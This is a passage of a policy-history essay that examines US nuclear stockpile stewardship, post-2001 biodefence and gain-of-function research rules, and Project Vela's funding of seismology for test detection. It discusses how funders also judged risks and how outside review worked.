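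In 1997 the Energy Department expected to spend $40 billion on the program over ten years, according to Physics Today's *Without Explosions to Test the Aging Nuclear Arsenal*. Gusterson puts the early budget at $4.5 billion a year and the 2015 budget at more than $8 billion. Most of the increase is inflation, since $4.5 billion in 1995 was worth about $7 billion in 2015. But the budget grew even after inflation, although the laboratories had asked only to keep what they had.

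Some of the money went to supercomputers, through the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). In 1993 the planners thought they had about ten years before the last designers with testing experience retired, and by then they wanted computers 10,000 times as fast as the best available in 1993. If speeds had doubled every 18 months, the industry's usual rule of thumb, computers would have become only about 100 times as fast in ten years, and reaching 10,000 times would have taken about 20 years.

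The Energy Department planned to spend $940 million on ASCI by 2002. Its first big machine, at Sandia, cost $46 million and linked about 9,200 ordinary Intel processors to perform a trillion calculations a second. By 2016 the program had reached 200 times its original target of 100 trillion. Reis says the laboratories became the American computer companies' biggest customers and drove the whole high-performance computing industry. He is describing his own program, but few other customers would have bought a larger machine every time the industry could build one. Parallel computing was already becoming available, so ASCI probably brought these machines forward by some years, ten at most.

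The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Livermore, was harder to build. It aims 192 laser beams at a tiny fuel pellet to set off a small fusion reaction. In 1997 the Energy Department expected construction to cost $1.1 billion. Two years later the energy secretary learned that the project was late and over budget, and his advisory board's task force concluded that "No one gets a passing grade on NIF management" (American Institute of Physics, *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns*, 2000).

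GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the Department of Energy. By then the official estimate was $3.3 billion, but the auditors thought the full cost was closer to $4 billion. They also worried about the rest of the stewardship program, and GAO's *Follow-up Review of DOE's National Ignition Facility* repeated their advice that the department not move money from other weapons work to the facility until it had studied the effects. Livermore finished the facility in 2009 for $3.5 billion, $1.4 billion more than the full 1997 estimate, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010).

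Livermore hoped to achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver, by late 2012. It succeeded in December 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the reaction released 3.15. The current record was set in April 2025, when the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules and the reaction released 8.6 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The facility as a whole still uses much more energy than it produces.

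The government certified its warheads every year during that delay, so it evidently didn't need ignition to keep them reliable. NIF's defenders can argue that the failures were useful. According to a 2012 Energy Department report, the experiments released less energy than the computer models predicted, and it's better to find errors in the models in a laboratory than in a weapon. NIF also gave new scientists practice on similar physics. Both are good reasons to run a research facility, but they make it difficult to say how large a facility the stockpile required.

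### Payment for restraint

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the program an expensive political payoff to the laboratories' scientists for accepting the treaty. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who had argued for a ban at O'Leary's meeting, told Physics Today that the program was less about preserving the stockpile than about "preserving the weapons-designer community".

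Von Hippel had also served on an Energy Department panel that reviewed NIF's security implications. He said some members had concerns about the facility but took no strong stand against it because they feared damaging the chances of a complete test ban. The payment therefore helped quiet the treaty's supporters, who would otherwise have been the program's most natural critics.

NRDC also thought the program had a second purpose. In 1997 it obtained a classified plan known as the Green Book and published an assessment called *End Run*. According to the extract in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Alleges US Nuclear Weapons Design Programme* (1997), NRDC concluded that the department wanted to model each stage of a weapon so accurately that designers would no longer depend on tests. A lawsuit by 39 organizations later forced the release of a declassified October 1997 plan. The Los Alamos Study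 Group, a disarmament group, pointed out that the plan included developing "new nuclear options for emergent threats", which the department had strenuously denied.

The Clinton administration had said publicly that it had no such aim. In July 1996, Robert Bell, a White House arms control official, said the United States wasn't looking for technological ways to "build new weapons types, absent testing", according to Arms Control Today's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program*. The department said it would make only minor modifications to existing weapons.

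NRDC was right about the capability, whatever officials intended. In *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper for the National Defense University, Zimmerman and Dorn (2002) predicted that designers could use the new computers and data from more than 1,000 old tests to bring new weapons into service without testing them, as long as the designs stayed close to proven ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012) stated in a briefing that the program requires the ability to "design nuclear weapons without conducting a nuclear test". This overlap is hard to avoid because a laboratory that can predict how an old warhead will behave after its parts are replaced can also predict a good deal about a new warhead that resembles it.

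Gusterson also explains why the laboratories adapted so well. Tests had served not only to check weapons but also to train young designers and let them earn their place among colleagues, and the new experiments and simulations did the same for designers. Within a decade the laboratories went from insisting that testing was essential to saying that it wasn't, and they persuaded their own staff. Gusterson says in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Tests Have Changed, but They Never Really Stopped* that "Business is booming, even without nuclear testing". A research project summarized by Grantome found that efforts to convert the laboratories to other work had largely failed, because Congress and the executive branch showed little enthusiasm and the laboratories' culture hindered the change.

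Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who had publicly disagreed with his laboratory about the need for tests, wanted to take the cheaper option of replacing ageing warheads with identical copies. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1999, made a similar case for "curatorship" and argued that much of the budget went towards changing weapons that had no safety or reliability problem. Under such a plan, the laboratories would have needed fewer designers and given them less work.

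Defenders of the program reply that without it the laboratories would have fought the treaty, and the United States might have resumed testing. The laboratories, the military and the Energy Department had indeed pressed for as many as 15 full-scale tests and for smaller ones up to ten years into the future. Clinton also openly relied on the laboratory directors' assurances when he chose a complete ban. But Congress had imposed the moratorium before the program existed, so the laboratories did not have a veto over limits on testing. They would have been more likely to win an exception for small tests than to restore the old testing program.

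The laboratories' cooperation mattered more after 1998. The 1992 law's ban on testing ended if another country tested after September 1996, and India and Pakistan both did so in 1998. Since then, American restraint has depended mainly on presidents' choices. A president whose laboratories reported that they could no longer vouch for the weapons would have come under heavy pressure to test. The program gave the laboratories a way to investigate problems without testing, and it probably helped keep the moratorium going.

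That justifies paying for a program, but not necessarily one of this size. The people best able to judge what the weapons needed worked for the laboratories that would receive the money. The plan's cost was also close to the old testing budget, as one would expect if the laboratories' usual income had influenced it as much as the technical problem did.

It's easier to say what would have happened to weapon design without the program than what would have happened to RLHF without safety funding. Rival companies could have invented RLHF, but nobody else was going to employ American warhead designers. The program's planners expected the experienced designers to retire within about a decade. Without the program or something like it, the country would have lost much of its ability to design warheads.

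### Certification, outside review and Congress

The government's main technical check came from JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise it on defence. A JASON panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported that copying old warheads wouldn't be enough to maintain confidence in them for several decades, and supported a broader program to detect and understand ageing. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) objected that the department hadn't asked JASON which projects were essential or good value. Mello also doubted the group's independence, because many members, including Drell, had close ties to the department.

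Drell, too, had argued for a test ban at O'Leary's meeting. His position resembled that of the reviewers on von Hippel's panel, who wanted the treaty and so had a reason to want the program to succeed. Outside review could still settle technical questions. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most of the plutonium cores in American weapons would last at least 85 years, and JASON reviewed the work. The reviewed estimate weakened one argument for replacing the weapons, but JASON could not stop anyone from designing replacements.

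The annual certification began when Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did so, and said someone should ask them again every year. Congress later passed a law requiring the three directors and the commander of US nuclear forces each to assess the weapons annually. Their findings go to the president and Congress.

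This control worked well for its purpose. It made named people stake their reputations on an answer, and year after year they reported no need to test. In August 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the laboratories, said there were "no technical reasons" for a test. But the assessment concerns whether the weapons work, and it doesn't require the directors to report whether the program is making new weapons easier to design.

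NRDC had proposed a rule that would have let the laboratories replace most components of a warhead, but would have treated any change to the nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear explosion, as contrary to the intent of a test ban. Inspectors could have applied this rule without guessing at designers' motives. But by NRDC's count, the department was already planning to certify three warheads after changes to the package.

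Congress had the strongest control because it could withhold funding. In 2005 it directed NNSA to find out whether the stewardship program's tools could produce a new, highly reliable warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design this Reliable Replacement Warhead, and each produced a concept. Congress then declined to authorize development of either one and did not reverse that decision. But the laboratories' designers had gained experience from the competition, and Reis and colleagues say much of the analysis proved useful for upgrading existing warheads.

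### New warheads and the order to test

Congress had resisted new warheads, but it funded early work on the W93, which the first Trump administration proposed in 2020 for submarine-launched missiles. The government says the W93 will draw on previously tested designs and won't need an explosive test, the approach Zimmerman and Dorn described in 2002.

The second Trump administration has reversed Obama-era prohibitions on new warheads and capabilities, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. For fiscal year 2026, NNSA requested $4.2 billion for the research and engineering part of its weapons budget, over a third more than it requested the year before.

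The stewardship facilities have adjusted quickly. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that NIF has completed its first fusion experiment for "stockpile modernization", although damage to its optics has temporarily limited the laser's energy. In April NNSA (2026) approved a more powerful laser to help assess and modernize the country's weapons. In August NNSA signed an agreement with Pacific Fusion, a startup building a fusion facility in Albuquerque, where it plans to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade. The Journal describes such experiments as a way to check new designs as well as old weapons. The government didn't have to create a new design program when its policy changed, because stewardship had kept the people and supplied the equipment.

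On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department conducts such tests, and that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary didn't clarify the order. A few days after the announcement, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests wouldn't involve nuclear explosions. In December the Congressional Research Service still couldn't say what policy change, if any, would follow.

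In the annual assessment, the directors can tell a president that no weapon needs testing, but that does not address Trump's stated reason for the order, which was what other countries were doing. Stewardship makes tests unnecessary, but it also helps preserve the ability to conduct them. Clinton required the laboratories to remain able to resume testing within two to three years, and NNSA has funded that readiness through its other weapons programs since 2010, when it stopped funding it separately.

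Some of the strongest objections to the order came from people who knew the weapons program well. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued that renewed American testing would give Russia and China an excuse to test and catch up, because the United States has data from far more tests and much better computational tools. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found other specialists who agreed. The laboratories opposed a test ban in the 1980s, but stewardship has since given the United States a lead that is easier to keep while nobody tests. Even people who want a strong arsenal therefore have a reason to support the moratorium.

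Other countries have less reason to admire the program. According to IEER (1996), a report from a research group critical of it, countries without nuclear weapons had hoped a test ban would prevent the design of new warheads. The testing moratorium is still in place, but it has not fulfilled that hope.

The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by September 2026, when the Journal described the fusion experiments as a substitute for it. On 30 September NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small foreign tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects this experiment to allegations that China tests in secret. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing visits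 to each other's nuclear sites. Even if such visits showed that neither country was testing, both could go on designing warheads by simulation, which the test-ban treaty doesn't prohibit.

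## Biodefence and research on more dangerous pathogens

Within a month of the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). In response, the United States greatly expanded its biodefence, the effort to detect biological attacks and protect people from them. In 2008 the FBI alleged that the attacker was a scientist in the Army's own biodefence program.

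### The expansion after 2001

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, spent roughly $50 million on biodefence in 2001 and about $1.5 billion in 2003. Some of the new money went to high-containment laboratories, where researchers work with germs that can cause serious or fatal disease. Before the attacks, the country had five laboratories at the highest safety level, the level used for the most dangerous germs. By 2007 Congress's auditors at GAO counted 15, including at least one still being planned.

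The number of laboratories at the next level down also grew. A press report reposted on Seenthis cites GAO figures of a little more than 400 high-containment laboratories in 2004. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) lists 1,362 registered to handle the most tightly regulated germs in 2008 and 1,495 in 2010. Another laboratory, planned for animal diseases, was estimated to cost $1.14 billion to build.

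Nobody had worked out how many laboratories the country needed. GAO found in 2009 that each agency had judged its own needs and built what Congress would pay for. GAO considered this understandable in an emergency, but recommended that a single body assess the needs and risks of the whole system. The White House's national security staff replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy later took over the question and thought such a study would be too broad and cumbersome. In December 2025 GAO still listed the recommendation as not carried out.

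The science office also disputed that more laboratories had meant more risk. GAO replied that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so the chance of an accident somewhere rises with the number of laboratories. If each of n laboratories has an independent chance p of a serious accident in a year, then

chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each laboratory had a 0.1% chance of an accident each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one accident nationally would be 33% a year with 400 laboratories and 78% with 1,500. Safer buildings lower the risk at each laboratory, but to keep the national risk at 33% with 1,500 laboratories, each would have had to be nearly four times as safe.

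Builders near a new top-level laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut a buried grounding cable, and nobody noticed until the power failed. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that CDC stopped shipping its most hazardous materials in July 2014, after one incident exposed staff to anthrax and another involved a shipment of bird flu.

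### The suspect in the Army's laboratory

The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. GAO told Congress that the allegation had raised new concerns about insiders misusing the laboratories' materials and technology.

The FBI had traced the spores, partly by genetic analysis, to a flask in Ivins's care, and asked the National Academies to review the science. Their committee concluded in 2011 that scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from. Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The committee didn't contradict the FBI. The FBI replied that it had also relied on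 ordinary detective work.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, a defensive program supplied the skill and the spores for the attack, which then justified a much larger defensive program. The evidence isn't strong enough to be sure of that. But even if Ivins was innocent, any program that trains people to handle anthrax gives them skills they could misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* warns that these laboratories could become a source of materials or training for an attack, though they also help the country respond to one.

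### Why a defensive purpose is hard to verify

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping germs and toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. An inspector might find the same germ, equipment and expertise in both cases. The amount is a poor guide to the purpose because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small one.

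The convention also has no inspectors, so nobody checks the yearly declarations that members are supposed to exchange about their defensive programs. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly ran a huge weapons program for years. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets. That September, shortly before the anthrax letters, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Officials said the work was defensive, and it may well have been, but another government would have had to take their word for it.

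Regulators inside the United States face a milder version of this problem. They can usually trust a virologist who says she wants to prevent a pandemic, but they can learn little from her intentions about what would happen if the virus escaped or someone else copied her work. American rules have therefore focused on what an experiment might produce.

### The 2011 influenza dispute

H5N1 bird flu passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997. The authorities stopped that outbreak by killing every chicken in the territory, but the virus later spread through birds in many other countries. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. It almost never passed between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so.

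That year two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered versions of the virus that could spread between mammals. This was *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists change an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. Supporters expected that health officials who knew which genetic changes to look for could spot a dangerous strain in birds before it caused a pandemic, and that governments could check in advance whether their vaccines and drugs would work against it.

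In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended that the two papers leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Flu researchers then agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the new rules the government issued soon after the experiments resumed.

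The board reversed itself in March 2012. It had seen revised papers and heard more about the viruses, and there was no practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. It voted unanimously for full publication of the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of the Rotterdam paper. Both appeared within three months.

The board could do little to control the risk by then, because the viruses already existed and many people had read the manuscripts. It could have done more before NIH funded the work, which is why later rules focused on funding.

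A refusal by NIH probably wouldn't have prevented the discovery for long. A laboratory in Harbin, China, published related flu experiments in 2013, although the earlier papers may have encouraged it. But a delay could still have been useful. NIH had funded both teams, even though they were in different countries and looked like independent rivals, so it could have held both back while it decided what precautions they needed.

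### Whether the benefits came

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) examined the results of gain-of-function research that could make germs more dangerous to people. It found that the work had improved knowledge of how germs infect people, spread and cause disease. It also found broad agreement that the research can be risky, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

The evidence on both sides is thin. When GAO reviewed the literature, hardly anyone had measured the benefits, despite more than a decade of argument about whether they justify the risks. GAO searched several databases and found 11 relevant publications, of which seven were commentaries and only two were research articles. It also used seven policy reports and interviewed eight experts.

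The surveillance claim has held up better than the vaccine claim. The CDC compiled a list of genetic changes for laboratories to watch for in H5N1, drawing partly on studies like those of 2011. But the list is useful only where someone is collecting samples from birds and sequencing the virus quickly, and coverage was poor in many of the places where the virus was spreading. The same change can also have different effects in different strains. Vaccine makers can prepare for H5N1 using strains found in nature, so they probably needed little from the altered viruses, though these probably gave them more reason to hurry.

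### The pause and the 2017 framework

The CDC accidents of 2014 revived the dispute. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more infectious or more harmful. The pause affected 18 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and NIH later exempted seven of them, including work to develop animals for testing MERS treatments.

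NIH also had to decide which other projects the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes one such decision in 2016. An informal committee of NIH scientists discussed whether a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China needed stricter review, then let it go ahead without looking much further. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group hostile to this research, but it based its account on government emails. The decision attracted little notice until COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether that pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

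In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a permanent framework. NIH would refer a proposal to its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, if researchers could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use a more dangerous version of a germ that might cause a pandemic. A department panel would weigh the risks and benefits and make a recommendation, which NIH didn't have to follow.

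The panel had reviewed only three proposals by January 2023, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Two were flu projects from the Rotterdam and Wisconsin laboratories, and a journalist revealed in 2019 that the department had cleared them. Three proposals in five years is surprisingly few, given that the 2014 pause still covered 11 projects after the exemptions. Some of the drop is legitimate because the framework was narrower, and researchers may have avoided proposing experiments that would face a long review. But NIH may also have failed to refer projects the panel should have seen.

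GAO couldn't rule this out because the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", the test for whether a project needed review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended in 2023 that the department set a clear standard and be more open about who reviewed projects and how. The department had done neither by December 2025.

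### A replacement that never took effect

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. More experiments would need special review, though the rules were narrower than an earlier draft that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy also put research on germs that could cause a pandemic under the same oversight as *dual-use research*, whose results can be used both to protect and to harm.

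Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found unusual agreement about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus and complained mainly that the public would learn little about the reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had warned against impeding useful virus research, also welcomed it, but said much would depend on how officials interpreted it.

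The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May Donald Trump signed an executive order that required the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order left it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and NIH began suspending projects that June.

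The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts and wanted strict limits, told Reason (2025) that he was very disappointed. NIH also appeared to still be funding some risky virus research. For more than ten months after the deadline, the United States had neither the policy that Lipsitch and Gronvall had both welcomed nor the stricter one promised to critics.

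### The rules in late 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding research that aims at any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it to spread, weakening a vaccine's effect on it, and bringing back an extinct one. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

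Projects that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can go ahead after review. The researcher and a university committee must write a risk assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome. A single national board then has 90 days to make a recommendation. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose all federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

The new policy covers every disease-causing organism, whereas the 2017 framework applied only to those that might cause a pandemic. It doesn't cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money, although the government says it will look for ways to control such research. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms, until someone proposes to make them.

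The line between banned and reviewable research is blurry because it depends on "substantial risk", for which the policy gives no figure. Under a footnote to the ban, reviewers should also weigh any contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm. Depending on how cautious they are, reviewers could use that footnote to permit a great deal of research or ignore it. Lipsitch said the effect could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

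Agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. A list of regulatory changes kept by Harvard Medical School, with entries up to 16 November, included no NIH guidance for this policy. The projects NIH had already flagged remained paused. NIH was considering a separate draft policy on laboratory safety, which would extend its existing rules on genetic engineering to all biological hazards. It had closed public comments on that draft in October.

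### What broad limits cost

Many virologists and other microbiologists think the new rules will stop work that protects people. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that shutting down research in some of the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of taking the risk of a ban. Gronvall, who welcomed the 2024 policy, thinks its replacement is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

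The suspended projects give them good evidence. NIH had halted 40 projects by the time the policy appeared, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reaction. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But it kills more than a million people a year. To find better drugs, researchers need to know how the bacterium becomes resistant to existing ones, and resistance is on the list of seven outcomes. Some of the other halted projects were antibody studies.

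A long pause sets a project back even if it later resumes. A researcher whose work stopped in June 2025 had lost 17 months by late November 2026, more than a quarter of a five-year grant. In 2014 NIH exempted some paused projects within months, which suggests that a government can pause a broad category of research with fairly little disruption if it quickly exempts the work that should not have been included.

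These drawbacks are a much weaker argument for making a virus that is likely to cause a pandemic more transmissible. Only a small part of virology involves such experiments. Surveillance and vaccine development mostly rely on samples from nature, and GAO found no agreement that the riskiest work had led directly to vaccines or drugs. Defenders of this work can fairly answer that basic research often brings benefits indirectly and late. But an accident could kill people who never agreed to take part, so researchers who want to do it should have to show what it would add beyond safer methods.

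A good rule would therefore be strict about a few experiments and leave most others alone. The 2024 policy came closer to that than the 2017 framework, which led to almost no reviews, or the 2025 suspension, which applied to a good deal of tuberculosis research.

An American funding ban may also drive the work to foreign governments or private companies, which it doesn't bind, and NIH loses its power to set safety conditions when it stops paying. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, told the Senate in 2024 that the American system was arguably the most rigorous in the world and that other governments drew on it (Wolinetz (2024)). This risk is a reason to be careful with bans, but a weak reason to fund an experiment that is too dangerous to do anywhere.

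### The funder as judge

Throughout these changes, the agencies that paid for the research also judged its risks. NIH funded the 2011 flu studies and managed the advisory board that reviewed them. During the pause, NIH scientists decided which of the agency's projects it covered. Under the 2017 framework, NIH chose which projects to refer for review, its parent department reviewed them, and NIH made the final decision.

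This can go wrong even when officials are honest. By the time they consider the risk, their agency has usually judged the proposal to be good science, and may have supported the laboratory for years. Referring it for review delays a project they like and invites public criticism, while nobody will discover a mistaken decision not to refer it if nothing escapes. Because "reasonably anticipated" is undefined, officials could resolve every doubt in the project's favour without breaking a rule.

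The arguments for letting funders judge the research they want to fund are good reasons to put virologists on an independent board and make it publish its reasoning, but they don't justify leaving the decision with the funding agency. Funders understand the science and have some reason to be careful, because an accident would embarrass them. An outside board could be too cautious, since people would blame it for an outbreak but not for a vaccine that nobody invented. Outsiders may also have conflicts of interest, as some did in the reviews of the nuclear weapons laboratories.

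Some members of Congress have proposed completely separating the funding of risky research from its oversight. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Risky Research Review Act* would create an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Under versions introduced in March 2025, federal agencies would need the board's approval to fund high-risk life science research, so NIH couldn't overrule it.

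The July 2026 policy makes review only partly independent. Its board must include experts from fields such as medicine, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, and members must not have conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set up the board, and it can only make recommendations to them. The board must publicly report its recommendations each year, while the agencies report to the White House on the projects it reviewed. Unless the agencies also publish their decisions, outsiders may have trouble finding out how often NIH ignores the board's advice.

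The board also depends on other people to send it the right projects. Researchers decide whether their own proposals might be dangerous, and their universities, which also want the grant, certify the answer. The funding agency then checks for anything they missed. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared safe, but it doesn't have to audit any. The threat of losing five years of funding should make people more careful, but it also gives anyone who discovers a mistake a strong reason to keep quiet.

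In an emergency, or when research is critical to national security, an agency can ask the board to finish its review within 30 days. A project qualifies only if the head of the agency judges, before the review begins, that its potential benefits exceed its potential risks.

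## Nuclear test detection and the growth of seismology

Seismologists can monitor nuclear tests without knowing how to build a bomb, whereas biodefence laboratories have to keep the germs they defend against. In 1959 the US Defense Department began funding seismologists on a large scale through Project Vela, because American officials doubted that anyone could reliably detect a secret underground test. The program improved detection, and its instruments also gave geologists some of their best evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large moving plates.

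### The argument in Geneva

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to plan a system for policing a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, and the scientists had seismic records from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). They still agreed that such a system was feasible.

That October the United States carried out more underground tests. Its seismologists concluded from the new records that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet scientists rejected this when the two sides met again in late 1959. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, uses the transcripts to show how they got different formulas from the same explosions:

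American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

Here M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviet team had left out data from the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes. For a 1-kiloton test, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. An explosion would have to be 3.5 kilotons to reach 4.2 by the American formula.

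The difference mattered because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. By the American figures, monitors would have to pick out a 1-kiloton test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong. The final Soviet figure was 3,000.

Barth found no evidence that either team argued a case it didn't believe. Yet every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though some of the Americans, such as the physicist Hans Bethe, strongly supported arms control. The two governments never settled the question and left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

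### The Berkner panel

In January 1959, before the second Geneva meeting, a White House panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner considered how to improve the planned system without adding staffed stations. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) reported that seismology had received less support than many other sciences and that vigorous research was certain to improve detection.

The Geneva plan relied mainly on the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every station should record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. But if the event is small or far away, background noise can hide the first movement.

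Among other remedies, the panel proposed studying the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which seemed to differ between earthquakes and explosions. It also wanted to increase the number of seismometers at each staffed station from 10 to 100. If the noise at each instrument were unrelated, averaging ten times as many recordings would make the signal about 3.2 times clearer (√10). The panel expected an improvement of only 1.5 to 2.5 times, presumably because instruments close together pick up some of the same noise.

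The *Memorandum for Killian* (1959), sent to Eisenhower's science adviser, reports that by March the panel wanted a centrally funded research program, with a committee of scientists to review it. Several of the panel's members were seismologists recommending money for their own field. But their main promise, that new instruments would detect smaller explosions, was easy to check.

### What Vela built

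The Defense Department started the program that September through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), researchers in the program's seismic branch, Vela Uniform, were to detect weaker events, find reliable ways to tell explosions from earthquakes, and develop methods for inspecting suspicious sites. Inspections also required locating events more accurately.

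Federal spending on seismology rose from about $500,000 in 1957 to almost $30 million in 1961, according to the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*. Vela and related work cost $202 million before 1970. Seismology, which only a few dozen institutions in the world had practised, became, in Barth's words, "a major academic-industrial-military endeavor".

The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network was the most useful thing Vela paid for, and it was fairly cheap. It had 123 stations, mostly at institutions that already studied earthquakes or seemed likely to start. Each had a crystal clock and six seismometers, three for fast vibrations and three for slow ones. Earlier stations used different instruments, so seismologists had trouble comparing their records. The new stations all responded to the ground in the same way, and a calibration pulse at the start and end of each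 record let a researcher anywhere check this. By 1967 Vela had contributed about $9 million to the network, less than 5% of its seismic spending before 1970. Foreign institutions had added perhaps $6.5 million and American ones $2.7 million, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*.

Vela also built seismic arrays, which are groups of instruments that work together as a single, more sensitive detector. Two of the largest were in Montana and Norway; the Norwegian array was called NORSAR.

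Another branch of the program, Vela Hotel, used satellites to watch for explosions in space and the atmosphere, according to Defense Media Network. The first pair were launched in October 1963, days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. From 1967 the satellites also recorded brief flashes of gamma rays that didn't look like nuclear explosions. In 1973 scientists at Los Alamos reported 16 of these gamma-ray bursts and ruled out the Earth and the Sun as their source. Astronomers now trace them to collapsing stars and colliding neutron stars. Nobody had been looking for the bursts, though other spacecraft would probably have found them within a few years.

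### The same records for bombs and continents

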